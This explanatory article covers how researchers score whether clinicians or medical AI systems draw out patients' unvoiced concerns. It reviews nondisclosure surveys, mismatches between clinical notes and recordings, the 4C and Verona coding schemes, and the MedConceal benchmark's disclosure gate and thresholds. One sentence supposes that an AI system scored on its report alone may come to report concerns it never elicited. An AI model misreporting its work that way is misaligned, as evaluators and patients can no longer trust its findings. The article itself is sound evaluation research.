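# Scoring whether a clinician or medical AI elicited a simulated patient's hidden concerns

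## What does it mean to elicit a concern that a patient is holding back?

Patients often leave a consultation without mentioning something relevant to their care, such as a fear about the diagnosis, a mistaken belief about a drug or a bill they cannot pay. Researchers now test AI systems, as well as people, on how well they draw out these concerns. In many of these tests, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text) plays the patient. The tests are hard to score because the doctor or AI system conducting the interview can name the right concern without having heard it from the patient.

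In an invented case, Mr Hale is 54, and his blood pressure has gone up since his last visit. His chart, the case summary a clinician sees before the conversation starts, lists two daily tablets, a late repeat prescription and a job lost in the spring. Dr Amin and Dr Brook interview him separately. Dr Amin asks how he is getting on with the tablets, and he says fine. She remarks that plenty of people struggle to keep up with them, and waits. He then tells her that he takes them every other day because he can't pay for a new box until the end of the month. Dr Brook asks about headaches, salt and exercise, gets a clear answer each time, and reminds him to take the tablets daily. Neither he nor Dr Brook mentions money. Afterwards both doctors write in their reports that he is worried about the cost of his medication.

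Both are right. Mr Hale's worry is a *hidden concern*, which means a fear, misconception, communication difficulty or practical obstacle that a patient has but does not volunteer. Dr Amin *elicited* it, which means that she got him to disclose it during the dialogue. Dr Brook learned about headaches and salt by *extraction*, which means collecting facts that a patient would readily give. Her line about cost is a *post-hoc guess*, a concern that a clinician reports after the dialogue because the chart suggests it or because it is likely, although the patient did not disclose it.

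There is nothing wrong with the inference itself. Anyone who reads about the lost job and the late prescription should suspect money trouble, and Dr Brook could have said so: some people find their tablets hard to afford after losing a job, is that true for you? Had Mr Hale said yes, he would have disclosed the concern and she would have elicited it. She stopped at the suspicion. (Whether a correct suspicion should earn any credit in a score is a separate dispute.)

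### How often patients withhold, and why

Researchers have to ask patients outside the consultation to learn what they leave unsaid. Barry, Bradley and colleagues did this in *Patients' unvoiced agendas in general practice consultations* (2000), with patients of 20 general practitioners in England. They interviewed each patient before the appointment about symptoms, fears, theories of the illness, hopes for the visit and anything the patient did not want the doctor to do. Then they recorded the consultation, interviewed the doctor the next day and interviewed the patient again a week later. They analysed 35 of the 62 complete cases in detail.

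Four of the 35 patients voiced everything on their agenda, but 24 of the 33 who had symptoms told the doctor about all of them. Patients most often left out worries about the diagnosis and the future, their own ideas about what was wrong, side effects, a wish not to have a prescription, and social circumstances. The sample is small, and the researchers chose it for variety and recruited mainly for visits likely to involve a decision about drugs, so four in 35 is not a rate for general practice as a whole.

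Barry and colleagues would have missed most of this if they had only had the recordings. By the criteria of an earlier study that looked only at consultations, 15 of the 35 would have counted as straightforward. Using the interviews as well, they counted three. A scorer therefore needs a separate record of the patient's concerns, because a transcript doesn't include the ones the patient kept back.

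In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018) report two online surveys of US adults from 2015, one of 2,011 people with a mean age of 36 and one of 2,499 people aged 50 or over. They asked respondents whether they had ever avoided telling a health care provider any of seven things. In the younger sample 81.1% had, and in the older one 61.4%. People most often withheld that they disagreed with a recommendation (45.7% of the younger sample and 31.4% of the older) or didn't understand instructions (31.8% and 24.3%). Fewer had withheld information about diet, exercise or medication.

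The surveys also asked for reasons. The percentages below are shares of withheld items, and respondents could tick several reasons for each.

| Reason for not telling, in Levy and colleagues' surveys | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want a judgement or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour is | 75.7% | 61.1% |
| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
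| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Did not want to take up more of the provider's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not think the provider could help | 27.7% | 28.9% |

These figures count whether patients had "ever" withheld something, so they do not give the chance that a patient withholds something at a particular visit. Both samples came from paid online panels. The survey did not offer the first reason in the table as a reason for withholding disagreement or misunderstanding, the two most common items. None of the seven items is a fear or a money problem, so the figures do not cover Mr Hale's worry. Still, most of the leading reasons are about how the clinician will react, which suggests that how a clinician asks matters, as well as whether they ask.

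Sometimes, though, patients don't mention something because nobody asked. *Traditional and Complementary Medicine Use among Cancer Patients in Asian Countries*, a systematic review, covers 14 studies of why cancer patients had not told their doctors about such treatments. Nine reported that the doctor had not asked, and in six of those this was the main reason. A patient like that needs a plain question, and getting the answer is closer to extraction than to elicitation. "Hidden" therefore covers a range, and at one end is the herbal remedy that a patient discloses as soon as somebody mentions it.

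At the other end, a direct question may not bring out the concern. In *Patients' experiences of seeking help for emotional concerns in primary care*, patients found it hard to open up to their general practitioner and often needed a "run up", such as starting with a physical complaint. They expected the doctor to pick up the cues. In *Every structure we're taught goes out the window*, general practitioners describe leaving silences, telling the patient that such feelings are normal, and rephrasing a question when the patient seems blocked. Dr Amin's remark and her pause are techniques of this kind.

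Patients with the most to lose by withholding information are somewhat more likely to withhold it. Levy and colleagues found higher odds of withholding among respondents who rated their own health as worse, in both samples. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, which surveyed people in potentially life-threatening situations, found the same in its older sample. It also found higher odds among women in both of its samples.

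Whether patients write or speak may also affect what they disclose. O'Connor and Frias (2025), in *Lying to your doctor*, surveyed 158 younger and 149 older adults and found that lying to doctors about health behaviours was common in both groups. The younger adults said that writing down their concerns before the visit would make them more honest.

### What people tell a chatbot

If patients hold back because they fear judgement, they might tell an AI more than they tell a doctor, and there is some evidence for this. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes interviews in which users called language models free of judgement and said they felt safe sharing their most intimate thoughts with them. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 18% of 3,488 US adults said they use chatbots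 to get health information that they are uncomfortable talking about. Gallup surveyed more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025, according to HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information*. West Health, Gallup's partner in the work, reports that among respondents who had recently used AI for health, 18% had been too embarrassed to talk to a person and 21% had felt dismissed or ignored by a provider.

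Experiments suggest, however, that people tell a chatbot less than they would tell a doctor. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote simulated reports of an unusual headache or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a doctor or a chatbot would read them. Reports for the chatbot were about a tenth shorter (228.7 characters against 255.6) and less useful for judging urgency, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. The researchers suspect that people give a chatbot less information because they expect it to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular to them, and that distrust and privacy worries also contribute.

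Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ends with them being asked whether they see or hear things that others don't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor on a screen and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the on-screen doctor and the chatbot was not statistically significant, and participants shown the on-screen doctor also tended to think they were dealing with a machine. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people would disclose less to a chatbot than to a doctor in person, but it is weaker evidence that the machine rather than the screen is the cause.

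I suspect the surveys and the experiments are both right, because they describe different people. People who turn to a chatbot out of embarrassment have chosen it, while the experiments assigned people to one at random. Chatbot users also differ among themselves. In the Pew survey, 29% of those who use chatbots for health were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% were not too comfortable or not at all comfortable. These findings therefore don't show whether patients are generally more guarded with an AI clinician than with a human one.

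People also leave things out without any motive. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios to act on, most of them with help from a language model of the 2024 generation. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's opening message contained only part of the relevant information, and in 7 of those 16 the user added more symptoms later. The participants were playing a part, so they had nothing of their own to be ashamed of. Their omissions are failures of extraction, and a system could fix them by asking more questions without showing that it can draw out a fear.

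Patients may also not tell their doctor that they have used AI. In the Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits*, 82.5% of the 519 people who had used AI before a visit said they had not told a physician. The survey did not confirm that they ever saw one, so this is not a rate of concealment. Of all respondents, 71.8% thought that physicians should ask about AI use.

### Why the difference matters in care

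A clinician who infers a patient's worry may be wrong. In Barry and colleagues' study, one mother brought in her three-year-old daughter with a cough. She wanted the doctor to check the child's chest and ears and was not keen on antibiotics, but she voiced only three of the nine items on her agenda. The doctor assumed she wanted antibiotics and prescribed amoxicillin. He later told the researchers that he had realised from her body language that he had misread her, and that he need not have prescribed. The mother took the prescription as a sign that the infection must be serious and gave her daughter the full course.

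A correct guess can also mislead, because it comes without the details. Dr Brook knows that Mr Hale worries about cost, but not that he takes half his tablets. She sees high blood pressure on what looks like a full dose, so she may well add a third drug, making his treatment even harder to afford. Dr Amin has the same line in her report, but she would not make that mistake because she knows about the half doses.

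The patient has also not agreed to discuss an inferred worry or have it written down. Levy and colleagues found that, about a third of the time, people who withheld information gave not wanting it in their medical record as a reason. A clinician who records a guess can therefore put in the record what some patients kept quiet to keep out of it.

It is harder to say how much harm results from unvoiced concerns. Barry and colleagues counted 14 consultations with problem outcomes, such as major misunderstandings or drugs not taken, and traced at least one problem in each to something unvoiced. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 31 of the 35 patients had left something unvoiced. The individual cases are more persuasive than the count. In one, a lorry driver told his doctor almost everything but did not mention that he dreaded antidepressants. The doctor prescribed sleeping tablets,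 but the patient thought they were antidepressants and never collected them.

### What a score has to work with

Barry and colleagues needed home interviews to find out what their patients were hiding. Evaluators have a cheaper method, which is to write the concern in advance and have somebody act it. A *standardised patient* is a person trained to play a patient case consistently. A *simulated patient* is a patient played by a language model from a written profile, with instructions to hold the concern back until the clinician has done enough to draw it out. After the dialogue the clinician submits *findings*, each a category and a short description of one concern. A second language model often serves as the judge, reading the findings beside the concerns in the profile and deciding which of them are the same. Three standard measures then summarise the result:

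- Precision is the share of the clinician's findings that are correct.
- Recall is the share of the patient's hidden concerns that the findings cover.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is high only when both are high.

Suppose a patient has three hidden concerns and the clinician reports four, two of them correctly. Precision is 2/4, or 0.50, recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. Mr Hale has one hidden concern. Dr Amin and Dr Brook each correctly reported that concern and nothing else, so both score 1.0 on all three measures. A score that distinguishes between the two doctors has to use the dialogue as well as the report.

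*MedConceal* (Han, Chan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to score whether an interviewer elicited a patient's hidden concerns. In this benchmark, human clinicians and AI systems interview the same simulated patients. *MedConceal* argues that earlier tests of medical dialogue either gave the model the patient's concerns at the start or mainly rewarded collecting facts that a patient would readily disclose.

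## How has elicitation been scored in human clinicians?

Examiners of medical students and doctors have long kept two records that would distinguish Dr Amin from Dr Brook: one of what happened in the consulting room and one of what the doctor wrote afterwards. Researchers who compare the two regularly find entries in the notes that nothing in the consultation supports. Other researchers have coded recordings of real visits for who raised a problem and what the doctor did about it.

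### The script, the checklist and the note

Howard Barrows of the University of Southern California began using standardised patients in the 1960s, according to StatPearls' *Set Up and Execution of an Effective Standardized Patient Program* (2023). He trained them to portray people with multiple sclerosis and to evaluate students. In the 1970s Paula Stillman of the University of Arizona trained actors to play the mothers of child patients, so that students could learn to take a history.

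A script keeps the performances consistent. For each of the 14 cases in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, experts wrote a storyboard and used it to train professional standardised patients. A script can also set what the actor volunteers and what he reveals only when asked. Suppose an examiner turns Mr Hale into a case. The actor opens by saying that he has come about his blood pressure, and he answers questions about headaches and salt straight away. He also mentions, unprompted, that it has been a difficult spring. He admits to skipping tablets only if the candidate follows up that remark or asks how he is managing with them.

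After the encounter, the actor playing the patient fills in a checklist of what the candidate asked and did, and the candidate writes a note. In the US licensing examination for osteopathic physicians, candidates saw 12 standardised patients for 14 minutes each and had nine minutes after each one to write the note. It covered what the patient reported, what the candidate found on examination, an assessment and a plan. The actor and the candidate write without seeing each other's records, so a disagreement between the two is informative.

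A checklist can show that the candidate asked about the patient's tablets, but it covers only the items its writers thought of, and an actor who completes it from memory can make mistakes. Some researchers now use language models to mark transcripts. The rubric in *Large language model evaluation and feedback of transcribed simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* lists 55 pieces of information for the student to obtain in the history and has a separate part for the assessment and plan.

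### Entries with nothing behind them

An *error of omission* leaves out of the note something that belongs in it. An *error of commission* puts in something that did not happen, such as the answer to a question that the candidate never asked. (Researchers also count transcription errors, in which the candidate writes a real finding down wrongly.)

Dr Brook makes an error of commission if she writes in the history that Mr Hale worries about the cost of his tablets when he didn't tell her so, even if he does worry about it. Writing in her assessment that cost may be a problem is not an error, because it presents the idea as her own suspicion.

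*Do students do what they write and write what they do?* (2006) compared students' notes with videotapes of their physical examinations of standardised patients in three scenarios. Only 8 of the 207 notes (4%) were complete and accurate. A note could fail for leaving out a single detail, so this figure does not show how many students recorded something they had not done.

*Evaluation of the congruence between students' postencounter notes and standardized patients' checklists* (Worzala, Rattner and colleagues, 2008) distinguished between leaving out things the student had done and recording things the student had not done. The standardised patients completed checklists, and a physician who had read only the students' notes filled in a parallel set. Students documented 71% of the items they performed and left out 29%. Of the findings they did document, 6% were inconsistent with the patient's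 checklist. About half the students had no such entries, and a few had many.

The osteopathic examiners tried to identify that minority. From 2007 they told candidates that misrepresenting findings could fail them, and they set up a procedure for catching it. *Patterns of Misrepresentation of Clinical Findings on Patient Notes* (Sandella, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Physicians who know the case mark the notes and flag any with two or more discrepancies, such as listing no allergies for a patient whose script includes a penicillin allergy. A marker who relies on the script can spot an invention that contradicts it, but not one that happens to be true, like Dr Brook's.

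The examiners' second filter is an algorithm that picks out candidates who scored below average at gathering information but above average on the parts of the note that report it. (The matched-but-no-reveal rate in *MedConceal* is based on the same suspicion of a good report after a poor interview.) A physician then compares at least three of the candidate's notes with the video. If two of the three misrepresent findings, or one does so several times, staff physicians review all 12 encounters and a committee decides whether there is a consistent pattern.

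Of the 12,510 candidates tested between July 2007 and June 2010, 24 (about one in 520) failed for this reason. They made 662 errors of commission, from 12 to 60 each, with 378 in the history and 284 in the physical examination. The largest group, with 151 errors, concerned the patient's background (past illnesses and operations, medicines, allergies and family history). Another 99 concerned lifestyle, including occupation, smoking and alcohol. Sandella and colleagues suggest that a candidate may realise while writing that an item matters, and include it because she believes she asked about it or knows she should have.

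The examiners caught and failed one in 520 candidates for a repeated pattern of unsupported entries. This figure does not estimate how many candidates invented something, and Worzala and colleagues' results suggest that a single unsupported entry is common. Markers also find such errors more easily in the history than in the examination, so the split between the two may partly reflect how easily markers can detect them.

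### When the doctor does not know

An *unannounced standardised patient* is an actor who visits a practice posing as an ordinary patient, usually with a hidden recorder. The doctors have agreed to take part but are not told which patient is the actor, so unlike examination candidates, they may not know when they are being watched. The systematic review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* found that doctors seldom detected the actors in the three studies that checked. It also notes that researchers who observe real patients have less control over the case but probably learn more about everyday care.

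Weiner, Wang and colleagues, in *How accurate is the medical record?*, compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with such recordings. They counted 636 errors. The physicians had left out 455 findings and recorded 181 that had not occurred. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. In 21 cases the note justified a higher bill than the recording did, and in four a lower one. Doctors therefore have a financial reason to write down more than they did. Students in an examination also have a reason to do this, and an AI system may acquire one if its score depends on the report alone.

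Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, sorted each item by whether coders heard it on the recording and whether it appeared in the note. The table uses their labels for the four resulting categories. They applied these categories to tasks such as screening for depression, but the same categories would also fit a concern about cost.

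| | In the note | Not in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Heard on the recording | Correct (Dr Amin's line about cost) | Undocumented |
| Not heard on the recording | Fictitious (Dr Brook's line about cost) | Unperformed |

Actors made 217 visits to 59 primary care providers in New Jersey. Fictitious entries in the providers' notes made up 18% of items before the providers received feedback on their performance and 16% afterwards. The fall was small even though the providers knew by then that researchers were comparing their notes with recordings. The question closest to Mr Hale's case was why a patient with diabetes was not taking the medication as prescribed. Providers identified the reason 59% of the time before feedback and 60% after it.

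An entry that a recording does not support may not be fictitious, because the doctor may have another source. Schwartz and colleagues allowed for this by treating anything on the intake forms as if the patient had said it in the visit. Doctors have more such sources for real patients, including earlier appointments and other people's notes. In Berdahl, Moran and colleagues' *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (2019), observers followed nine emergency medicine trainees through 180 encounters. They could corroborate 38.5% of the groups of symptoms that the trainees had documented asking about, and 53.2% of the body systems they had documented examining. The researchers say only that some documentation "may not accurately represent" what the physicians did. An actor playing a patient has no earlier appointments, so an unsupported entry is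 easier to interpret.

Clinical notes can also omit concerns that patients disclosed. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* examined 49 recorded visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and found that the notes left out most of the issues patients raised themselves. When the clinician brought up a psychosocial issue, 92% of notes included it, compared with only 45% when the patient brought it up, according to the Regenstrief Institute (2024). A score based on notes would therefore miss many concerns that patients had disclosed, as well as credit some that they had not.

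### Following a clue into the plan

A note can accurately record a visit in which the doctor chose the wrong plan. If Dr Brook raises Mr Hale's dose and records that she did, a reviewer who reads only the note would see a sensible response to high blood pressure, even if she overlooked something in his life that made the plan inappropriate. Saul Weiner, Alan Schwartz and their colleagues call such a plan a *contextual error*. They call the overlooked circumstance a *contextual factor*, and the clue that should make a doctor ask about it, such as a missed appointment or a late prescription, a *contextual red flag*. Their list of ten areas where these factors arise includes money, competing responsibilities, emotional state and attitude to illness, so it covers much of what counts as a hidden concern.

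*Uncharted territory*, by Schwartz, Weiner and colleagues, draws on a study in which actors visited 111 internists as unannounced standardised patients. They presented four cases, each in several versions. In one case, the patient had worsening asthma and, in some versions, could not afford the inhaler. Every version included a hint of a hidden problem, but the problem was real only in some, so the researchers could distinguish doctors who investigated the hint from those who assumed they knew what it meant. Doctors provided appropriate care in 73% of visits where following the guidelines was enough, and in 22% of those where they also had to take a contextual factor into account.

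The errors would have cost about $174,000 over 399 visits. Reviewers could have found only $8,745 of that, or 5%, from the medical records. These are estimates based on reimbursement rates, and Schwartz and Weiner own a company that offers such assessments. But pricing the errors differently would be unlikely to close so wide a gap.

Real patients have no script, so the team developed a coding scheme called Content Coding for Contextualization of Care, or 4C. Patients carry a recorder into the visit, often concealed, and trained coders answer four questions:

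1. Was there a clue? A coder searches the medical record for red flags and listens for others on the recording.
2. Did the clinician probe it? The coder first writes a model question, along the lines of asking what has changed in the patient's life since his blood sugar was last under control, and then listens for something close to it.
3. Did a contextual factor come out? It may follow the probe, or the patient may mention it without one.
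4. Did the plan take account of it? The coder writes a model response and again listens for something close.

Coders record the answers separately so that they can distinguish a factor the clinician drew out from one the patient volunteered. The *4C Analysis Coding Manual* (2019) includes separate guidance for plans that address a patient's context when the clinician never probed. Weiner (2014), describing how the team developed the scheme, reports that coders agreed 88% of the time on whether the clinician had probed, 94% on whether a factor emerged and 85% on whether the plan addressed it. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76, 0.88 and 0.69, respectively.

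The team has used 4C in two large studies at Veterans Affairs clinics. *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2013) covered visits to 139 doctors in training. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) covered 4,496 recordings of 666 clinicians, many of whom were receiving feedback on earlier recordings.

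| | Weiner and colleagues, 2013 | Weiner and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Red flags | 548 | 6,860 |
| Red flags the clinician probed | 177 (32%) | 3,768 (55%) |
| Contextual factors that came out | 208 | 2,985 |
| Factors the plan addressed | 123 (59%) | 2,120 (71%) |
| Good outcome where the plan addressed the factor | 71% | 73% |
| Good outcome where it did not | 46% | 46% |

A good outcome here means the original red flag improved, for instance blood pressure fell. Both outcome comparisons are observational, so easier problems or more cooperative patients may explain part of the difference.

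The larger study also gives some idea of how much a doctor could infer from a clue alone. When clinicians probed a red flag, they learned of a contextual factor 57% of the time. A doctor who assumed a problem behind every clue would have been wrong in up to 43% of those cases (some patients may have had one and kept quiet), and would still have had to guess what the problem was. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen sharply. The physician asked why and learned that somebody had twice stolen the patient's medicines from the entrance to his apartment, which would have been hard to infer from a chart. The physician had the medicines sent to the clinic's pharmacy instead, and four months later the patient's blood sugar was nearly back to its earlier level.

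Clues also come from outside the chart. In *On paper it was a surgical success*, a 2026 interview study based on the 4C steps, specialists recalled 25 cases in which they had taken a patient's context into account. In 72% of the cases, the clue came at least partly from something the patient said, and in 44%, from medical facts. These percentages are only suggestive because the specialists chose the cases and described them from memory.

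Patients in the larger study revealed 821 of the 2,985 factors without a probe. If a scorer checked only whether a concern came up in the dialogue, the clinician would get credit for all of these. Patients also do not always benefit when they volunteer a factor. Another man with rising blood sugar mentioned, unasked, that a knee injury had stopped him playing basketball. His clinician examined the knee and prescribed painkillers, but did not discuss how he could exercise without straining it. Five months later his blood sugar had risen further.

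4C cannot detect a factor that nobody mentions. In the larger study, clinicians left 3,092 red flags unprobed, and patients volunteered 821 factors. If factors lay behind those flags as often as behind the ones clinicians did probe, about 950 more were never mentioned. This estimate is rough, because clinicians may have probed where a problem looked likely. Coders cannot check it, and Weiner and colleagues say 4C may therefore underestimate the number of contextual factors. It also means that a clinician who never asks will have few factors on record that she could fail to address in her care plans.

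Weiner and colleagues designed 4C partly in response to the older Roter Interaction Analysis System, which classifies each utterance in a visit and counts those that are patient-centred. They imagine a patient with high blood pressure who says how tough things have been since he lost his job. The doctor replies that she is sorry and that the economy is rough. Both remarks would count as patient-centred, even if the doctor never found out that he could not afford his tablets. 4C instead measures whether the doctor learned anything from the conversation that changed the care plan.

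### Who prompted the disclosure

The Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) cover only the moments when a patient shows distress. *Coding patient emotional cues and concerns in medical consultations* (Zimmermann, Del Piccolo and colleagues, 2011) sets out the definitions. A *cue* is a verbal or non-verbal hint at an unpleasant emotion that the patient leaves unclear. It may be a sigh, a vague word such as "so-so", or a metaphor, such as a patient saying that her whole chest is in a tight band. A *concern* is an explicit statement of a current or recent unpleasant emotion, such as worry about a blood test.

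In the Verona scheme, "concern" therefore means nearly the opposite of what it means in "hidden concern". A patient who keeps a fear to himself has a hidden concern, but the scheme counts a concern only once he states the fear openly. The scheme is also about emotions, so it doesn't capture every hidden concern. When Mr Hale tells Dr Amin that he can't pay for a new box until the end of the month, he names no feeling. Coders might mark a cue if the remark stood out from the rest of what he was saying, but the scheme has no code for the practical obstacle itself.

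For each cue or concern, coders also record who elicited it. It is *provider-elicited* if it follows logically from what the clinician just said, or if it comes after an open invitation, an expression of empathy or an encouraging "hmm". It is *patient-elicited* if the patient brings it up without such an opening. For example, a doctor asks whether a treatment has helped, and the patient says not very much, then adds that her husband complains about the cost and makes her feel guilty. Her guilt is patient-elicited, because the doctor asked only whether the treatment had helped.

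Two of these rules bear on guessing. If a doctor asks whether a patient is anxious and the patient says yes, coders record a provider-elicited concern, so a guess earns credit once the patient confirms it. The other rule is more generous: if the doctor just says "right" and the patient then says that she is worried about a blood test and upset about her daughter's car accident, both concerns count as provider-elicited, even though the doctor could not have known about the accident. The code is evidence that the doctor left room for the patient to talk, but it does not prove that she would otherwise have kept quiet.

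A 4C coder would probably treat the same "right" differently, because it does not resemble a model question about a red flag. The coder would record a factor that followed it as revealed by the patient without a probe. Anyone scoring elicitation has to choose between these two standards or say how much prompting is enough.

The choice is also hard to apply consistently. When 14 researchers coded six consultations using ten older systems, 186 of the 431 patient turns were marked by at least one researcher as containing some expression of distress, but only six were marked by all 14. With an early version of the Verona rules, kappas were 0.24 to 0.34 on who had elicited what and 0.48 on whether there was a cue or concern at all. After the group had spelled out which remarks count as an invitation and written a training package, two trained raters reached 0.70 on both questions, using 20 transcripts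 of psychiatric consultations. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend that new users test reliability themselves.

Some of the evidence for whether a clinician elicited a concern is nonverbal. The Verona Network on Sequence Analysis' current manual, *VR CODES* (2017), instructs coders to treat a concern as patient-elicited if the clinician said "hmm" in an annoyed tone or with her back turned. A coder with only a transcript could not apply that rule. The problem hardly arises in a text-only interview with a simulated patient, but such an interview also lacks encouraging signals such as nods.

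*Development of the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences* describes a companion scheme that classifies how the clinician responds to a cue or concern. It records whether the response refers explicitly to the cue or concern and whether it leaves space for the patient to say more. Silence and questions about the feeling leave space, while changing the subject closes it. *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns* applies both schemes to students' examinations with actors, and *Communication competences of multiple sclerosis neurologists during advance care planning conversations*, from 2026, applies them to practising specialists. Designers of simulated patients have also drawn on the schemes for the signals that a patient gives before disclosing anything.

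Like 4C, the Verona scheme starts from something a coder can observe. Dr Brook was polite and clear with Mr Hale, who gave no sign of distress, so a Verona coder would have nothing to mark. A 4C coder would find the late prescription in his record and see that Dr Brook did not probe it, but could not establish that he was short of money without having written his part.

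## How does a simulated patient withhold a concern, and when does it reveal it?

The person who writes a simulated patient's role knows which concerns the patient is hiding and can also decide what a clinician must do before the patient reveals them. The software that applies this rule is a *disclosure gate*. Some gates open when the clinician asks about the right topic, others when the clinician's manner is good enough. The gate also writes the reveal record, the simulator's turn-by-turn log of which concerns the patient has revealed, so the gate's design determines what an evaluator can conclude from that log.

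### Patients made from Reddit threads

Han and colleagues built the patients in *MedConceal* from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask doctors medical questions and moderators check the doctors' credentials. They downloaded posts and comments from July 2013 to January 2026 and kept threads tagged as answered by a physician in which a doctor and a patient replied to each other for at least eight turns. Longer exchanges are more likely to bring out details of the patient's life. A GPT model then ranked the eligible cases by how common the condition was, since rare conditions would have tested clinicians' medical knowledge as well as their conversational skills. The top 300 cases became the benchmark. The largest named specialties are gastroenterology (40 cases), general practice (29) and dermatology (28).

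Annotators turned each thread into a patient profile. The clinician sees only a short chart with a description of the patient, the reason for the visit, and the medical and surgical history. Only the simulator has the patient's personality, family, current life situation and list of hidden concerns. Each concern has a description, a category, a confidence score and supporting excerpts from the thread. If Mr Hale were one of these patients, his lost job would probably come under his life situation, so Dr Brook wouldn't see it and would have less to guess from.

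Han and colleagues worked out four categories with clinicians:

- *Misinformation or misconceptions* are false beliefs about a diagnosis, a treatment or its risks, including those that come from mistrust of doctors.
- *Emotional discomfort or fear* includes shame and stigma as well as anxiety.
- *Communication barriers* are difficulties in voicing a concern or understanding advice, for instance because of limited health literacy or a different first language.
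- *Financial or insurance-related concerns* extend to transport and time off work. Mr Hale's worry belongs here.

The threads are an odd source for withheld concerns, because the original posters had typed theirs out for a doctor to read. Han and colleagues argue that people may write anonymously what they would keep back in an ordinary consultation. This is plausible, since many people in Levy and colleagues' surveys feared being judged or lectured. But nobody asked the posters whether they had kept these concerns from their own doctors, so the threads are good evidence that a patient had the concern and much weaker evidence that the patient would have hidden it. Han and colleagues accept this, and call the labels "patient-text-supported reserved concerns" rather than true mental states.

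A clinician can meet these patients in two tasks. In *confirmation*, she tries to draw out as many hidden concerns as she can, then submits her findings. In *intervention*, she gets a different case with one primary concern, and the screen also shows her what the patient would prefer to do and the plan she should guide him towards. In both tasks, the patient gives short replies, raises one or two issues at a time, and avoids medical terms unless someone has already introduced them.

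### How a clinician's words open a concern

The simulator marks each concern as 0 (hidden), 1 (revealed) or 2 (addressed). After every turn by the clinician, a language model (gpt-5-mini in the main runs) scores that turn from 0 to 1 on each of ten signals. Han and colleagues adapted five of the signals from the Roter and Verona schemes for coding real consultations, took two from the Necessity–Concerns Framework, and devised the other three themselves. The framework relates whether patients follow a treatment to how much they think they need it and what worries them about it.

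| Signal | Origin | Scores high when the clinician... |
|---|---|---|
| Data gathering | Roter | asks for medically relevant information |
| Emotional responsiveness | Roter | acknowledges or validates a feeling |
| Partnership | Roter | invites the patient's preferences |
| Concern elicitation | Verona | invites the patient to voice worries |
| Space provision | Verona | leaves room for a longer answer |
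| Necessity support | Necessity–Concerns | explains why the plan is needed |
| Concern mitigation | Necessity–Concerns | deals directly with a worry or barrier |
| Plan specificity | New | gives concrete steps and warning signs |
| Pending-question coverage | New | answers the patient's latest question |
| Category-probing risk | New | asks in the benchmark's own labels |

An eleventh number, the word overlap, measures how far the words of the clinician's turn match the written description of a particular concern. A logistic model then combines all eleven into a score for that concern:

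p = σ((w + δ) · (z, o))

In this formula, z stands for the ten signals and o for the word overlap. Each input has a weight (w), which is adjusted for each category of concern (δ), so the same turn can count more towards a money worry than towards a fear. The model multiplies each input by its adjusted weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 using the function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ). Han and colleagues fitted the weights to labels that an automated pipeline had given to clinicians' turns. They call p a probability, but it is not a measured rate at which real patients reveal concerns.

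One good turn is usually not enough, because the simulator works from a moving average of the scores, which Han and colleagues call evidence:

E(t+1) = αE(t) + (1 − α)p(t)

The smoothing value α sets how much of the old evidence carries over. The simulated patient reveals a hidden concern if the evidence E reaches a high threshold once, or if it stays at or above a lower threshold for a set number of consecutive turns. Turns that ask about the benchmark's categories by name add nothing to E. Evidence can fade before a concern is revealed, but a revealed concern never becomes hidden again.

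Han and colleagues' sensitivity tests start from a smoothing value of 0.65 and a reveal threshold of 0.20. The table uses these values for the interviews with Mr Hale. The scores for each turn are invented.

| Clinician's turn | Score p | Evidence for the cost worry | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Amin asks how he is getting on with the tablets | 0.5 | 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 | Hidden |
| Dr Amin remarks that plenty of people struggle to keep up with them | 0.5 | 0.65 × 0.175 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.289 | Revealed |
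| Dr Brook asks about headaches | 0.1 | 0.035 | Hidden |
| Dr Brook asks about salt | 0.1 | 0.058 | Hidden |
| Dr Brook asks about exercise | 0.1 | 0.073 | Hidden |

Dr Amin opens the concern on her second turn. However many questions like these Dr Brook asked, her evidence would never pass 0.10, because an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. A run of turns scored 0.25 would open the concern on the fourth turn. Starting from zero evidence, a single turn would have to score about 0.57 to open it.

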